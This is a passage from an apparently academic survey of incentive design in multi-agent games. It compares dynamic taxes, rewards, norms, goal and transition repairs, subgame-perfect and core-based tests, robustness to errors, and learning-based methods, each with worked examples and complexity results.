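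The cycles must be cycles of runs, as in Hyland's version for Boolean games. The printed condition for concurrent games considers cycles of strategy profiles, which is too weak. Suppose a single player chooses once between left and right, with two different machines producing each choice. One edge can lead from the first "left" machine to the second "right" machine, and another from the first "right" machine to the second "left" machine. These edges form no cycle of strategies, but both changes can be profitable only if left is cheaper than right and right is cheaper than left.

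### When dynamic taxes achieve strong implementation

The main theorem on dynamic taxes gives two conditions for strong implementation of a specification φ:

1. G⁰ has an equilibrium that satisfies φ.
2. Some dynamic tax scheme T removes every equilibrium of G⁰ that violates φ.

Both conditions are clearly necessary, but their sufficiency needs proof, because T might also remove all the good equilibria, as the unequal taxes on the courier's trips do. Hyland solves this by taxing only the bad runs, but the supporting lemma covers only finite sets of equilibria, and a game usually has infinitely many bad ones.

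A different construction proves the theorem without this restriction. It fixes one good equilibrium of G⁰ and charges nothing as long as the players follow its run. Once they leave that run, it charges the taxes of T plus a large constant K per step, forever. A finite-state machine can implement these taxes because the chosen run ends in a repeating cycle. The good equilibrium remains an equilibrium because no player can achieve an unmet goal by leaving the run, and K exceeds any cost on it. On a bad equilibrium's run, some player had a profitable deviation under T. If that deviation leads to a run other than the chosen one, K applies to both runs and the deviation remains profitable. If it leads to the chosen run, it is profitable because the player avoids K.

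So whenever dynamic taxes can achieve strong implementation, they can do it with at least one good equilibrium in which nobody pays tax.

The theorem doesn't provide an algorithm, because it doesn't explain how to find T. The table summarizes what is known.

| Problem | Boolean games | Concurrent games with LTL goals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete, with static or dynamic taxes |
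| Strong implementation | Σ₃ᴾ-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard; no upper bound known |

Hyland and colleagues conjecture that strong implementation in concurrent games is harder than 2EXPTIME. The designer may have to reason about an infinite graph of deviations, and the complexity of deciding whether a game with lexicographic preferences has an equilibrium was unsettled in 2023. If each player can use only machines up to a fixed size, the graph is finite and a program can check the condition on cycles. For LTL[F] goals, a triple-exponential bound is known for dynamic incentives. Hyland and colleagues need this bound only for strong implementation, since weak implementation is 2EXPTIME-complete.

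### Taxes compared with rewards

For a player without a goal, only differences in cost matter, so a reward in one state has the same effect on behaviour as an equal tax in all the others. The two differ in who pays. In the payoff version of heads or tails, the designer could make the game end in state B by paying player 1 a reward of 1 at every step there, forever. A tax of 1 on player 1 in state A also works. Player 1 then receives 0 in either state and player 2 still prefers B, so the game ends in B, where no one pays anything but player 1 earns 0 per step instead of 1.

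Designers in Gutierrez and colleagues' model have a fixed budget for rewards, whereas taxes have no upper limit. The players' goals limit what taxes can achieve. The tax model gives players no way to leave the game, although a real operator might withdraw its robots if the taxes were too high. Hyland lists a requirement that players be willing to take part as a subject for further work.

Wooldridge and colleagues suggest several ways to choose among working tax schemes, based on each scheme's worst equilibrium. The designer could maximise the number of players who achieve their goals, minimise the total tax, or minimise differences in tax between players in the same position, comparing those who achieve their goals only with one another. Total tax can be a misleading measure of the burden. In the example with q and r, it is 0, although the scheme imposes a cost of 10 on player 2.

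Taxes also require the designer to observe more than rewards do. A reward scheme needs only the current state, but a static tax also needs the joint action, and a dynamic tax needs a record of past actions. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies designers who see only some of the variables. In a simplified version of an example from Hyland's thesis, one player controls two switches and wants at least one of them on. The designer wants both on but sees only the first. If the incentives favour turning the first switch on, or are neutral, the player may leave the second off. If they favour turning the first switch off, the player will turn it off and turn the second on. No incentive based on the first switch alone can therefore guarantee that both are on, whereas a designer who saw both could tax the player for leaving either off.

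Players may also make side payments to one another. In the example with q and r, player 1 would pay player 2 more than 10 to set q to true, which would make the tax unnecessary. Side payments can also work against the designer. If the designer taxed q instead, player 1 could offer to cover the tax, however high, because it puts its goal before its costs. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2013) shows how a designer can adapt taxes so that desirable outcomes remain achievable when players can make side payments.

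## Changing the goals, the available moves or who is in control

Rewards and taxes leave the players' goals and moves unchanged. A designer who can reprogram a component, rewire the system or block an action has other options, some of which work when no payment would. Almagor, Avni and Kupferman (2015), in *Repairing Multi-Player Games*, study three such options for concurrent games in which each player has a yes-or-no goal.

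In their example, two users each want a file from the other. A user can request the direct connection between them or fetch the file from a slower repository. The connection works in only one direction at a time. If only one user requests it, that user gets it. If both do, each picks 0 or 1, and user 1 gets the connection if the numbers match and user 2 if they differ. The game then stays in its final state forever. Each user's goal is to get the connection.

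At most one user can achieve this goal. A user who fails could always have achieved it by requesting the connection and, if necessary, picking the other number. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

### Changing what the players want

Each player has a set of target states, which it wants to reach, to visit infinitely often, or to stay in from some point on. For each player and state, there is a cost for adding the state to the player's targets or removing it, which is infinite if the designer may not make that change. Adding targets weakens a goal, and removing them strengthens it. The cost of a repair is the sum of the costs of its changes, and the problem is to decide whether some repair within the budget gives the game an equilibrium.

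Suppose every change has cost 1. The designer can add to user 2's targets the final state in which user 1 has the connection and user 2 has gone to the repository. Both users achieve their goals there, so the game now has an equilibrium. Strengthening user 2's goal also works. If winning the connection by picking numbers no longer satisfies user 2's goal, user 2 can achieve that goal only if user 1 goes to the repository. User 1 requests the connection instead, so user 2 has no profitable deviation.

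Both repairs cost 1, but the weakened goal satisfies two users and the strengthened goal only one. To account for this difference, Almagor and colleagues give the designer a reward that depends on which players achieve their goals, and ask for an equilibrium with at least a given reward. A designer with its own specification can make it the goal of an extra player who has no choices, set the cost of changing that goal prohibitively high, and receive a reward only if the goal holds.

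This is a form of weak implementation, since bad equilibria may remain. Almagor and colleagues defend it by arguing that players who agree to a repair will probably also follow a suggested equilibrium. The repair requires the players' agreement or access to their programs, because relabelling a state in the model has no effect if user 2's owner still wants the connection.

### Searching for a repair

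To check a proposed repair, a program computes each player's punishment region, the set of states from which the other players can together prevent that player from achieving its goal. A move is secure against a player if the player cannot get out of its punishment region by changing only its own action at that step. A run is an equilibrium run exactly when all its moves are secure against every player whose goal it misses. This adapts the theorem about punishment values to yes-or-no goals. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess the repair and the run and check them in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

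For players who want to visit their targets infinitely often, there is a faster method if some states are undecided, meaning that the designer may count them as targets or not, free of charge, and everything else is fixed:

1. Compute the cages, treating undecided states as non-targets.
2. Find a part of the graph that no run can leave and whose states can all reach one another. Its winners are the players with a target or an undecided state in it.
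3. If a path from the starting state to this part uses only moves that are doomed for all the other players, answer "yes". The run follows the path and then keeps visiting every state in the part. Undecided states count as targets for the winners only.
4. Otherwise, delete this part. In what remains, delete the moves that would let a losing player escape and the moves that lead to dead ends, and return to the second step. If nothing is left, answer "no".

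The method takes polynomial time because the program never has to choose among the smaller cycles within a part. Visiting more states can only add winners, which leaves fewer players to hold back. This shortcut fails for players who want to stay within their target states, because visiting more states can turn winners into losers.

When the number of players is not fixed, the only combination that Almagor and colleagues solve in polynomial time is undecided states with goals of visiting targets infinitely often. All the others they consider are NP-complete. The table gives their results for a fixed number of players. NP ∩ coNP contains the problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs.

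| Permitted changes | Visit targets infinitely often | Stay among targets | Reach a target | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Decide the undecided states | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Add targets, 1 each | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | – |
| Remove targets, 1 each | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | – |
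| Any change, 1 each | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Adding targets is easy when players want to reach or revisit one, because one addition per player is always enough. The designer picks a state that a run can keep returning to and makes it a target for everybody. If fewer changes are allowed, there are few enough that a program can try every combination. A player who wants to stay among its targets may need a cycle of new ones, but if the designer can only add targets, a shortest-path algorithm finds the cycle that needs the fewest additions.

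Removing targets is hard even with two players. In the proof, either player can steer the game to its own side. On player 2's side, player 2 names a topic and player 1 answers with a committee that deals with it. Every committee is initially a target for player 2. Player 1 has too many targets for the designer to remove, so an equilibrium requires that player 2 cannot win. The designer must therefore remove enough committees from player 2's targets to give player 1 a safe answer to every topic. Finding the smallest such set is set cover, which is NP-complete. Requiring a minimum reward doesn't change the complexity in any of these cases.

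### Redirecting a transition

The designer may instead be able to change where a joint action leads. For example, if several programs compete for a lock on a shared resource, redirecting a transition can give the lock to a different program. Each redirection has a penalty, which may again be infinite.

In the connection game, when user 1 has the connection and user 2 has gone to the repository, the designer can redirect one joint action back to the start. The users can then take turns, with user 1 getting the connection in the first round and user 2 in the second, so both achieve their goals. Both achieve their goals in every equilibrium, because either user can always get the connection when the other's strategy is fixed.

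The full version of the paper generalises this idea. If players want to reach their targets or visit them infinitely often, redirecting at most one transition per player is enough to join the targets into loops through the starting state. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed and every redirection costs 1. Almagor and colleagues show that it is NP-complete in the other cases, including two-player games in which some redirections are impossible. The problem is easier when the designer can redirect any transition, because this construction is then always available.

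### Paying for control

The designer can also choose some of the players to control and pay a price for each, such as a discount for customers who accept a restricted service. Announcing a leader's strategy, by contrast, requires control of one particular component.

Suppose controlling user 1 has cost 3 and controlling user 2 has cost 1. The lowest-cost repair is to take control of user 2 and send it to the repository. User 1 then requests the connection and achieves its goal. A program can search for such repairs by treating every state as a target for the controlled players, much as it sets a leader's weights to 0 in mean-payoff games.

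Finding the cheapest set of players is NP-complete if the players want to reach their targets, stay among them, or satisfy a parity condition. If they want to visit their targets infinitely often, the problem takes polynomial time, but only because the table of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so every group can be tried in time polynomial in the table's size. If only a few players act in each state, the table is much shorter and this case is NP-complete too.

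Almagor and colleagues state that the problem takes polynomial time for all goals when the number of players is fixed. Their proof doesn't establish this for parity goals, because it relies on the test for an equilibrium, which they place only in NP ∩ coNP.

### Norms, static and dynamic

A norm forbids certain players from taking certain actions. It is regimented if the system makes violations impossible, as when a server rejects a request. A norm that the system enforces by punishing violations works like a tax. A static norm depends only on the current state. In the connection game, a static norm that forbids user 2 from requesting the connection is enough to create an equilibrium.

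Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied static norms under the name "social laws" in 1995. Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani later connected norms with mechanism design. According to *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, they describe each player's preferences by LTL formulas with numerical values and look for a norm under which some Nash equilibrium meets the designer's objective. This is a form of weak implementation that uses prohibitions instead of payments.

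A dynamic norm is a finite-state machine, so it can take the past into account. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) gives the example of two users who each want to download from the other infinitely often. The designer wants them never to download at the same time, since this would overload the system. Without a norm, both users uploading at every step is an equilibrium that violates the specification. A norm that blocks user 1's uploads at odd steps and user 2's at even steps prevents simultaneous downloads and still lets both users achieve their goals.

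### How a norm becomes a player's strategy

Perelli finds norms by adding a player to the game. Each step of the original game becomes two. First the added player sees the current state and disables some of the other players' actions, then the original players choose among the actions that remain. The construction also rewrites the LTL formulas so that the extra steps do not affect them.

A strategy for the added player is a dynamic norm, a finite-state machine that reads states and outputs sets of forbidden actions. The added player is therefore a leader. Finding a norm under which some equilibrium satisfies the specification is cooperative rational synthesis, and finding one under which every equilibrium does is non-cooperative rational synthesis. Perelli shows that the cooperative problem is 2EXPTIME-complete and solves the non-cooperative problem in triple-exponential time. The triple-exponential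 bound may not be tight, since later methods for non-cooperative synthesis in turn-based games take only double-exponential time.

If the designer can block any action, the problem is much simpler. The designer can choose a run that satisfies the specification and, at each step, forbid every action except those on that run. Each player then has only one strategy, so this run is the only equilibrium run. The drawback is that the players no longer decide anything, but this method can enforce, in every equilibrium, any specification that some run satisfies. Even unlimited payments cannot always do this. Finding the norm is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary model checking.

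As with A-Nash, a norm can pass Perelli's test that every equilibrium meets the specification by leaving the game with no equilibria. Suppose two players can either play matching pennies or stay out, and both achieve their goals if either stays out. A norm that forbids staying out leaves only matching pennies, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so the norm passes the test for any specification.

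### Norms when the players' goals are unknown

Alechina, De Giacomo, Logan and Perelli (2022) drop the assumption that the designer knows what the players want, because this information is often unavailable in open systems, where different organisations supply the components. They state objectives in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of players can enforce. For example, an objective may require that ambulances can drive fast, or that a group of young offenders cannot hold a road race. Forbidding everybody to drive fast would prevent the race but also slow the ambulances, so the norm has to specify which drivers it restricts.

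In another example from the paper, player 2 can ask player 1 to work, and player 1 must have two steps of rest after each step of work. A norm with two memory states is enough. It forbids asking whenever player 1 is working and in the following step. The norm printed in the paper takes effect one step too late, so player 2 can ask twice in a row.

The paper's general construction has the same delay. The added player chooses which actions to forbid at the next step, whereas a norm can forbid actions immediately. A norm that never permits asking would become a strategy that still permits it at the first step. Perelli's two-step construction avoids this, and since it only doubles the number of steps, the complexity results should still hold. By those results, finding a norm takes double-exponential time if the norm must leave a group able to achieve something, and up to triple-exponential time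 if it must prevent a group from achieving something. Deciding which existing norms to remove to meet a new objective is 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Making sure that everybody can still move

The 2022 definition allows a norm to forbid all of a player's actions. The game then has no legal continuation, so the offenders cannot hold a race. A program that searches for norms could return such a norm as a solution.

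In *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025), Alechina, Logan and Perelli ensure that every player always has a legal move by including a "noop" (no operation) action that is always available and never illegal. The programming language in Perelli's earlier model provides a similar fallback, since a component with no active command leaves its variables unchanged.

If doing nothing is always legal, norms can stop players from acting but cannot make them act. In the game with two rooms, a static norm that forbids staying in a room makes the player keep returning to both, which no rewards attached to states can do. But if the player is always allowed to do nothing, no norm can prevent it from remaining in one room forever.

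He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)*, repair ill-formed games written in the Game Description Language, which researchers use to give game-playing programs the rules of unfamiliar games. A well-formed game must always leave each player a legal move until it ends, must end eventually, and must give each player some way to win. Their method searches for the smallest changes to the rules about legal moves and their effects that make a game well-formed. In one example, a player would win by moving right, but the rules allow only moving left, which loses. Adding one rule that makes moving right legal repairs the game. The method does not consider equilibria, so a repaired game may still have none.

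### What a norm costs

Blocking an action may cost money, for example for a ticket barrier or a change to the software. Perelli therefore assigns a one-off price to each action that the norm can ever block and looks for the cheapest set. Adding prices doesn't change the complexity, but the cheapest norm can be unfair. If each block costs 1 in the download example, the alternating norm costs 2. A norm that permanently stops user 1 from uploading also prevents simultaneous downloads and costs only 1, but user 2 never receives anything.

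In a second model, every use of a block consumes energy. A generator supplies this energy at a fixed rate, and a battery of limited size stores it. If a block uses 3 units and the generator supplies 1 per step, the norm can use the block at most once every three steps on average. This model also leaves the complexity bounds unchanged.

*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* also counts what the players lose. For example, one driver at a junction travels north and south, another travels east and west, and they crash if both go at once. Stopping the first driver has a cost of 100, perhaps because they are driving an ambulance, and stopping the second has a cost of 1. A traffic light that stops them alternately has a maximum cost of 100 in any step and an average cost of 50.5 per step.

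If the ambulance only has to keep crossing without a crash, a norm that stops the other driver at every tenth step is enough, because the ambulance can wait for those steps. The highest cost in any step is 1 and the average is 0.1. Stopping the other driver at every hundredth step lowers the average to 0.01. No finite-state norm has the lowest average, because lengthening the interval always lowers the average, but the ambulance must eventually be able to cross again. Alechina, Logan and Perelli therefore look for norms within a small ε of the best average, which they can find for a restricted class of objectives. Finding a norm with a limit on the highest cost in any step is no harder than finding one without a limit.

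### One game repaired in three ways

Suppose the designer of the connection game wants the two users never to request the connection at the same time. To include payments, suppose also that having the connection is worth 1 per step forever and not having it is worth 0. The table compares three repairs. Under each one, user 1 requests the connection and user 2 goes to the repository in every equilibrium.

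| Repair | Result for user 2 | What the designer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Add this outcome to user 2's targets | Achieves its new goal | Rewrite user 2's program or persuade its owner |
| Forbid user 2 to request the connection | Misses its goal | Intercept user 2's requests |
| Pay user 2 a reward of 1 in this outcome | Earns 1 per step | Observe the outcome and pay 1 per step forever |

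As in heads or tails, the payment works only if the designer knows how much the connection is worth to user 2, and no reward is enough if user 2 puts its goal before money. The norm works whatever user 2 wants, because it stops user 2 from making the request. But the designer must be able to block the request, which may be impossible if the users connect without a server.

The players may also be able to finance a repair themselves. Feinstein, Kupferman and Shenwald, in *Non-Zero-Sum Games with Multiple Weighted Objectives*, study turn-based games in which players promise to pay one another when they achieve their goals, and look for promises that make a desired outcome stable. Such promises also create an equilibrium in the connection game. If the connection is worth 2 and the users promise that whoever gets it will pay the other 1, both earn 1 whoever gets it. The designer pays nothing,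 but these promises do not enforce the specification, because it is also an equilibrium for both users to request the connection at once.

A norm can reduce the players' payoffs even when it costs the designer nothing. In the robots' game, the designer pays 3 units per step to keep the middle column clear with rewards. Forbidding the robots to enter the column removes this payment but lowers each robot's average payoff by 3/2, so together they lose exactly what the designer saves.

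## Testing the result under other assumptions about the players

The repairs for Nash equilibrium assume that players deviate one at a time, that threats deter them, and that the designer knows all the payoffs. If one of these assumptions is wrong, a repair that passed every earlier test can still fail.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

The reward scheme that keeps the middle column clear gives each robot a reward of 1 when both are in the lower row on their own sides, and 2 when both are in the upper row. It relies on robot B's threat to stay in the middle column if robot A returns to its deliveries. Robot A has good reason to doubt this threat, because robot B would average −1 by carrying it out and could average 1/2 by making deliveries instead.

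Subgame-perfect equilibria exclude such threats, because they must remain equilibria after every history. An example from Brice can be described as a game between a driver and a guard. The driver can wait in a car park or drive up to a barrier, where the guard can let the driver through or keep the barrier shut. Both earn nothing until the driver is through, and 1 per step after that.

If the guard threatens never to open the barrier, staying in the car park is a Nash equilibrium. So if the designer wants the driver to stay there, the answer to E-Nash is "yes" with a budget of 0. But a guard who faced the driver at the barrier would open it, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium keeps the driver in the car park unless the designer adds a reward of 1 for the driver there.

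Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, gave a general method for turn-based games. A requirement λ assigns to each state the lowest payoff that the player who moves there will accept. A run is consistent with λ if, for every state it visits, the player who moves there receives at least the payoff λ assigns to that state. The negotiation function turns λ into a new requirement, which assigns to each state the highest payoff that the player who moves there can secure when the others may only threaten to continue with runs consistent with λ. If the others have no such run, the value is infinite.

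The first application of the negotiation function starts with no requirements and gives the punishment values, 0 in the car park and 1 at the barrier. The runs consistent with these values are the Nash equilibrium runs. In the second application, the guard can no longer threaten to leave the barrier shut, because that would give the guard less than 1. The driver's requirement in the car park therefore rises to 1. A third application changes nothing, so these requirements form a fixed point. A run is a subgame-perfect equilibrium run exactly when it is consistent with some fixed point of the negotiation function. Staying in the car park gives the driver 0, less than the required 1, so it is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium run.

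Applying the function repeatedly does not always reach a fixed point. In one of Brice's games, the requirement in a state takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. Brice's algorithm therefore guesses a requirement and checks it with a game between two players, Prover and Challenger. Prover proposes a run consistent with the requirement, and Challenger, acting for one of the original players, accepts it or deviates. After a deviation, Prover must propose a new run.

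With this method, deciding whether a turn-based mean-payoff game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs between given bounds is NP-complete, as it is for Nash equilibria. The result does not cover games with simultaneous moves.

Credible threats can be harder to check when players have other preferences. In *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026) let each player rank finitely many kinds of run, each described by an automaton. Deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives every player at least a given result is EXPTIME-complete, even with three possible results per player. For Nash equilibria, the problem is only PSPACE-complete if the number of results per player is fixed.

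### When no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists

A strong implementation for Nash equilibria also works for subgame-perfect ones, provided that one exists. In mean-payoff games, there may be none.

Suppose two firms are in a dispute and take turns deciding whether to settle. If firm 1 settles, both earn 1 per step from then on. If firm 2 settles, both earn 2. While the dispute continues, firm 1 earns nothing and firm 2 earns 3. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to settle, it will wait. But if firm 1 always waits, firm 2 does better by never settling. Firm 1 should then settle at once, and if firm 1 is about to settle, firm 2 should settle first.

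Brice uses the negotiation function to prove that history-dependent strategies do not help either. The requirements develop as follows:

| Application | Firm 1 to move | Firm 2 to move | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | Each firm can settle |
| Second | 2 | 2 | Firm 1 can wait for firm 2 to settle |
| Third | 2 | 3 | Firm 1 will no longer settle for 1, so firm 2 can hold out |
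| Fourth | infinite | infinite | No run pays firm 1 at least 2 and firm 2 at least 3 |

Suppose the designer wants the firms to settle eventually. They do so in every Nash equilibrium, because firm 1 can always secure a payoff of 1 by settling. The game therefore passes the test for strong implementation with a budget of 0. It also passes a test that requires every subgame-perfect equilibrium to end in a settlement, but only because it has no subgame-perfect equilibria, which is another case of the temptation of chaos.

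Brice proposes achaotic verification, which considers the responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. Brice proves that every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists. Achaotic verification requires the leader's strategy to succeed against all the responses that this ε allows.

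In the dispute, the smallest ε is 1. At this value, both firms can keep arguing forever, since firm 1 would gain exactly 1 by settling. The designer therefore cannot count on a settlement under the achaotic test. If firm 1 receives a reward of 1 when it settles, it earns 2 whichever firm settles. A subgame-perfect equilibrium then exists, and the firms settle in every such equilibrium.

Checking whether a fixed strategy guarantees the leader more than a given payoff is coNP-complete, for both Nash and subgame-perfect responses. The achaotic version is complete for polynomial time with an NP oracle. The algorithm finds the smallest ε by binary search, then checks whether any response within this ε gives the leader no more than the given payoff. The weakness of this approach is that it applies the same ε to every player after every history, so a large ε caused by one conflict also allows irrational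 behaviour elsewhere.

### Players who act together

If the robots can make an agreement, the scheme for the middle column fails. They can both go back to deliveries and always leave their lower corners at the same time. Each then earns 1/2 per step from deliveries and still collects the reward of 1 every fourth step, so each averages 3/4 per step instead of the 1/2 it gets for keeping the column clear.

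The designer can prevent this by paying each robot 2 in both states, which raises the cost of the scheme from 6 to 8. Shuttling up and down then pays each robot 1 per step. A trip to the far corner and back takes a robot out of the paid states for at least three steps and brings two deliveries, worth 6 − 3 = 3, so it pays at most 1 per step. Since both robots already earn as much as they can, the non-credible threat is also unnecessary, and they can return to shuttling after any deviation.

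The usual test for agreements is the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. A group C has a beneficial deviation from a profile σ if its members have a joint strategy σ′ such that

payᵢ(σ′, τ) > payᵢ(σ)

for every member i of C and every strategy τ of the players outside C. The core consists of the profiles from which no group has a beneficial deviation. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* introduced this test into rational verification, and Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)*, studied it for finite-state strategies.

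In their example, two players choose left or right at every second step. If both choose left, player 1 earns 1, and if both choose right, player 2 earns 1. If player 1 always chooses left and player 2 always chooses right, both earn nothing, but this is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. It is not in the core, because the players could agree to alternate between both choosing left and both choosing right, and earn 1/4 each.

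Binding agreements between players can save the designer money. In the game where two firms choose a technical standard, strong implementation needed a reward of 1 because it was an equilibrium for both to keep the old standard. If the firms can sign a binding contract, they will both switch without the reward.

A strategy profile can be in the core without being a Nash equilibrium. For Nash equilibrium, a player's deviation is judged with the others' strategies fixed, whereas for the core, a deviating group must gain however the others respond. The game of heads or tails has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, but all its profiles are in the core. The loser cannot guarantee a win by changing its coin, because the winner might change too, and the two players cannot both gain by deviating together. A designer who expects deviations by single players and by groups should run both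 tests.

With mean payoffs, the core can also be empty. Suppose three players vote at every step on which of them receives a reward of 1, and the majority decides. Their payoffs add up to at most 1, so two of them receive at most 2/3 between them. Those two can outvote the third and divide the whole reward so that both gain. Every profile therefore has a beneficial deviation, and a designer who only checks that all core profiles satisfy the specification will again get a "yes" only because there are no core profiles.

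A group is harder to analyse than a single player because it has no single best value. A strategy that guarantees more to one member may guarantee less to another. Gutierrez and colleagues describe these trade-offs geometrically and use linear inequalities to find out whether the core is empty. Even checking whether a group can guarantee given payoffs to all its members is coNP-complete.

Najib's alternating-time temporal logic with mean-payoff guarantees can express part of the test. A formula is true when a group has one joint strategy that enforces a temporal property and guarantees certain average payoffs, whatever the others do. In Najib's main example, two robots must choose the same loading bay to move a pallet. A delivery from either bay earns 4 for the production line it serves. Other traffic can delay each delivery by a step, which lowers both lines' payoffs by 1. If the robots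 alternate between the bays and the traffic always delays them, each line earns 4 − 2 = 2 every six steps. The robots can therefore serve both lines forever and guarantee each an average of 1/3 per step, but no more.

To test a repair, a designer can calculate the payoffs on the intended run and check whether any group can guarantee all its members more. For the cheaper middle-column scheme, the formula with both robots and thresholds of 3/4 is true, so the robots can together guarantee themselves more than the intended run gives them. Each group needs its own check, and ten players form 1,023 possible groups. The designer also has to choose the higher thresholds, since the logic cannot search for them.

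Najib explains why the standard formula for the core does not carry over to mean payoffs. With yes-or-no goals, a losing player improves only by achieving its goal, so the formula can specify the improvement in advance. With mean payoffs, the improvement depends on the player's payoff in the profile under test, which the logic cannot refer to. Checking formulas of the full logic is 2EXPTIME-complete for finite-state strategies.

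### Small errors in the weights or the responses

In *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-Payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, Balachander, Guha and Raskin show how a small error in the weights can ruin a leader's strategy. In their example, the leader chooses left or right. After left, the follower's best response gives both players 10, while another response gives the follower 9 and the leader 0. After right, the leader receives 8. Left is better for the leader if the weights are exact. But if each weight may be wrong by up to 0.6, the follower's true payoffs for the two responses might be 9.45 and 9.55. The follower would then choose the second response, and the leader's payoff would drop from 10 to 0.

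Their alternative is to choose the strategy that is best against all responses within ε of the follower's optimum. If each weight may be wrong by δ, the difference between two payoffs may be wrong by 2δ, so the leader should use ε = 2δ. Here ε is 1.2, and the leader makes the right choice. Its payoff stays above 7.4 whatever the errors are.

Unlike the ordinary adversarial value, the value against these near-best responses is always achievable, though the leader may need infinite memory. Deciding whether this value exceeds a given number is in NP. The leader can also fix the payoff it needs and compute the largest ε that still guarantees that payoff.

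Payments need a similar margin. In heads or tails, a reward of 1 for player 1 in state B leaves no margin, but a reward of 2 keeps player 1 content with B as long as the error in each weight is less than 1/2.

For temporal specifications, however, a margin may not be enough. In the repaired robots' game, each robot averages 1 by always crossing through its rewarded square. Suppose robot A uses the other square on every thousandth crossing. It loses only 1/2000 per step on average, but if robot B is there each time, the robots keep meeting forever and violate the specification. Larger rewards increase the loss from each lapse but cannot rule out lapses by players who ignore small losses.

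The designer can still limit how often the robots meet. Each visit to a square outside its rewarded route lowers a robot's payoff by at least one unit. If each robot's average payoff is within ε of its maximum, the robots meet on at most a share 2ε of the steps, which is two steps in a hundred for ε = 0.01.

The reward machine that permanently stops a robot's extra rewards once the robot leaves its lane gives a stronger guarantee. Leaving once lowers the robot's average from 1 to at most 1/2, so a robot that ignores only losses below 1/2 will never leave deliberately. But a single accident, such as a skidding wheel, also ends the extra rewards, and the robot then has no reason to stay in its lane.

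### Unknown games and unknown payoffs

If the designer does not know how the game works, there is no graph to search. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the players learn strategies by playing repeatedly. Moves can have random effects with unknown probabilities, and each player wants to make a temporal formula as likely as possible, or as unlikely as possible. For example, an intruder might want to break in before the episode ends without ever colliding with anyone. The method has four steps:

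1. Turn each formula into an automaton that follows the episode and gives a reward at the end if the formula holds.
2. Train all the players together with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.
3. Fix the learned strategies and search for a better strategy for each player. If one of them could gain more than a set tolerance, train once more.
4. Play new episodes to calculate confidence intervals for the probability that each formula holds.

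Adalat and colleagues tested the method on eight games. The confidence intervals in the last step provide a guarantee about the learned strategies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, 738 episodes are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The evidence for equilibrium is weaker. If the search in the third step finds a better strategy, the learned profile is unstable, but a limited search may miss one. Only one of the algorithms is proved to converge to an equilibrium, and only under certain conditions. If training fails, the designer cannot conclude that the game needs repair, because the method of Adalat and colleagues does not cover proving that no solution exists. Finally, episodes have a maximum length, so the formulas cannot require anything to recur forever.

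Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, use machine learning to change a game's payoffs. One neural network proposes incentives, and another, trained beforehand, predicts the resulting equilibrium. The first network is then trained to reduce the designer's loss at that equilibrium. They applied the method to contracts, machine scheduling and finding payoffs that produce a desired equilibrium. For each task, they trained a single network for games with two to sixteen actions per player.

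These games last only one round, and the method uses correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each player its part, and no player gains by ignoring this advice. Nash equilibria are unsuitable for training because they are hard to compute, a game may have several, and they can appear or vanish suddenly as the payoffs change. The network predicts the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly over the joint actions.

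In the game of technical standards, this equilibrium recommends the old standard to both firms half the time and the new one otherwise, so it reveals the bad equilibrium. In general, the exact highest-entropy equilibrium gives some probability to every outcome that occurs in any correlated equilibrium, so a bad outcome with probability 0 cannot occur in any of them. But Thoma and colleagues need a small tolerance ε to make training work, and this gives every outcome some probability. The network's prediction is also approximate. The designer can therefore make bad outcomes rare on average but can no longer use this test to prove that none remains.

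In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a designer who knows how the system works but not what the players want. The state is a list of numbers, such as pollution levels in several countries, that changes linearly with the players' actions. Each player has a private target and incurs a quadratic penalty for missing it and for its own effort. Each season, the designer announces taxes and subsidies, observes the players' behaviour with some noise, and updates its estimates of their preferences. The designer also varies the payments randomly, by smaller amounts over time, to learn how the players react.

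Zhang and colleagues prove that behaviour converges to the social optimum. The average excess cost to society and the designer's average net payment both tend to zero. These guarantees are long-run, so early seasons may still go badly. The proof assumes that the game without payments has exactly one equilibrium, which removes the difference between weak and strong implementation. It also assumes that the players respond only to the current season's payments. A player who looked further ahead could act against its own interests for a few seasons to make the designer overestimate the subsidy the player needs.
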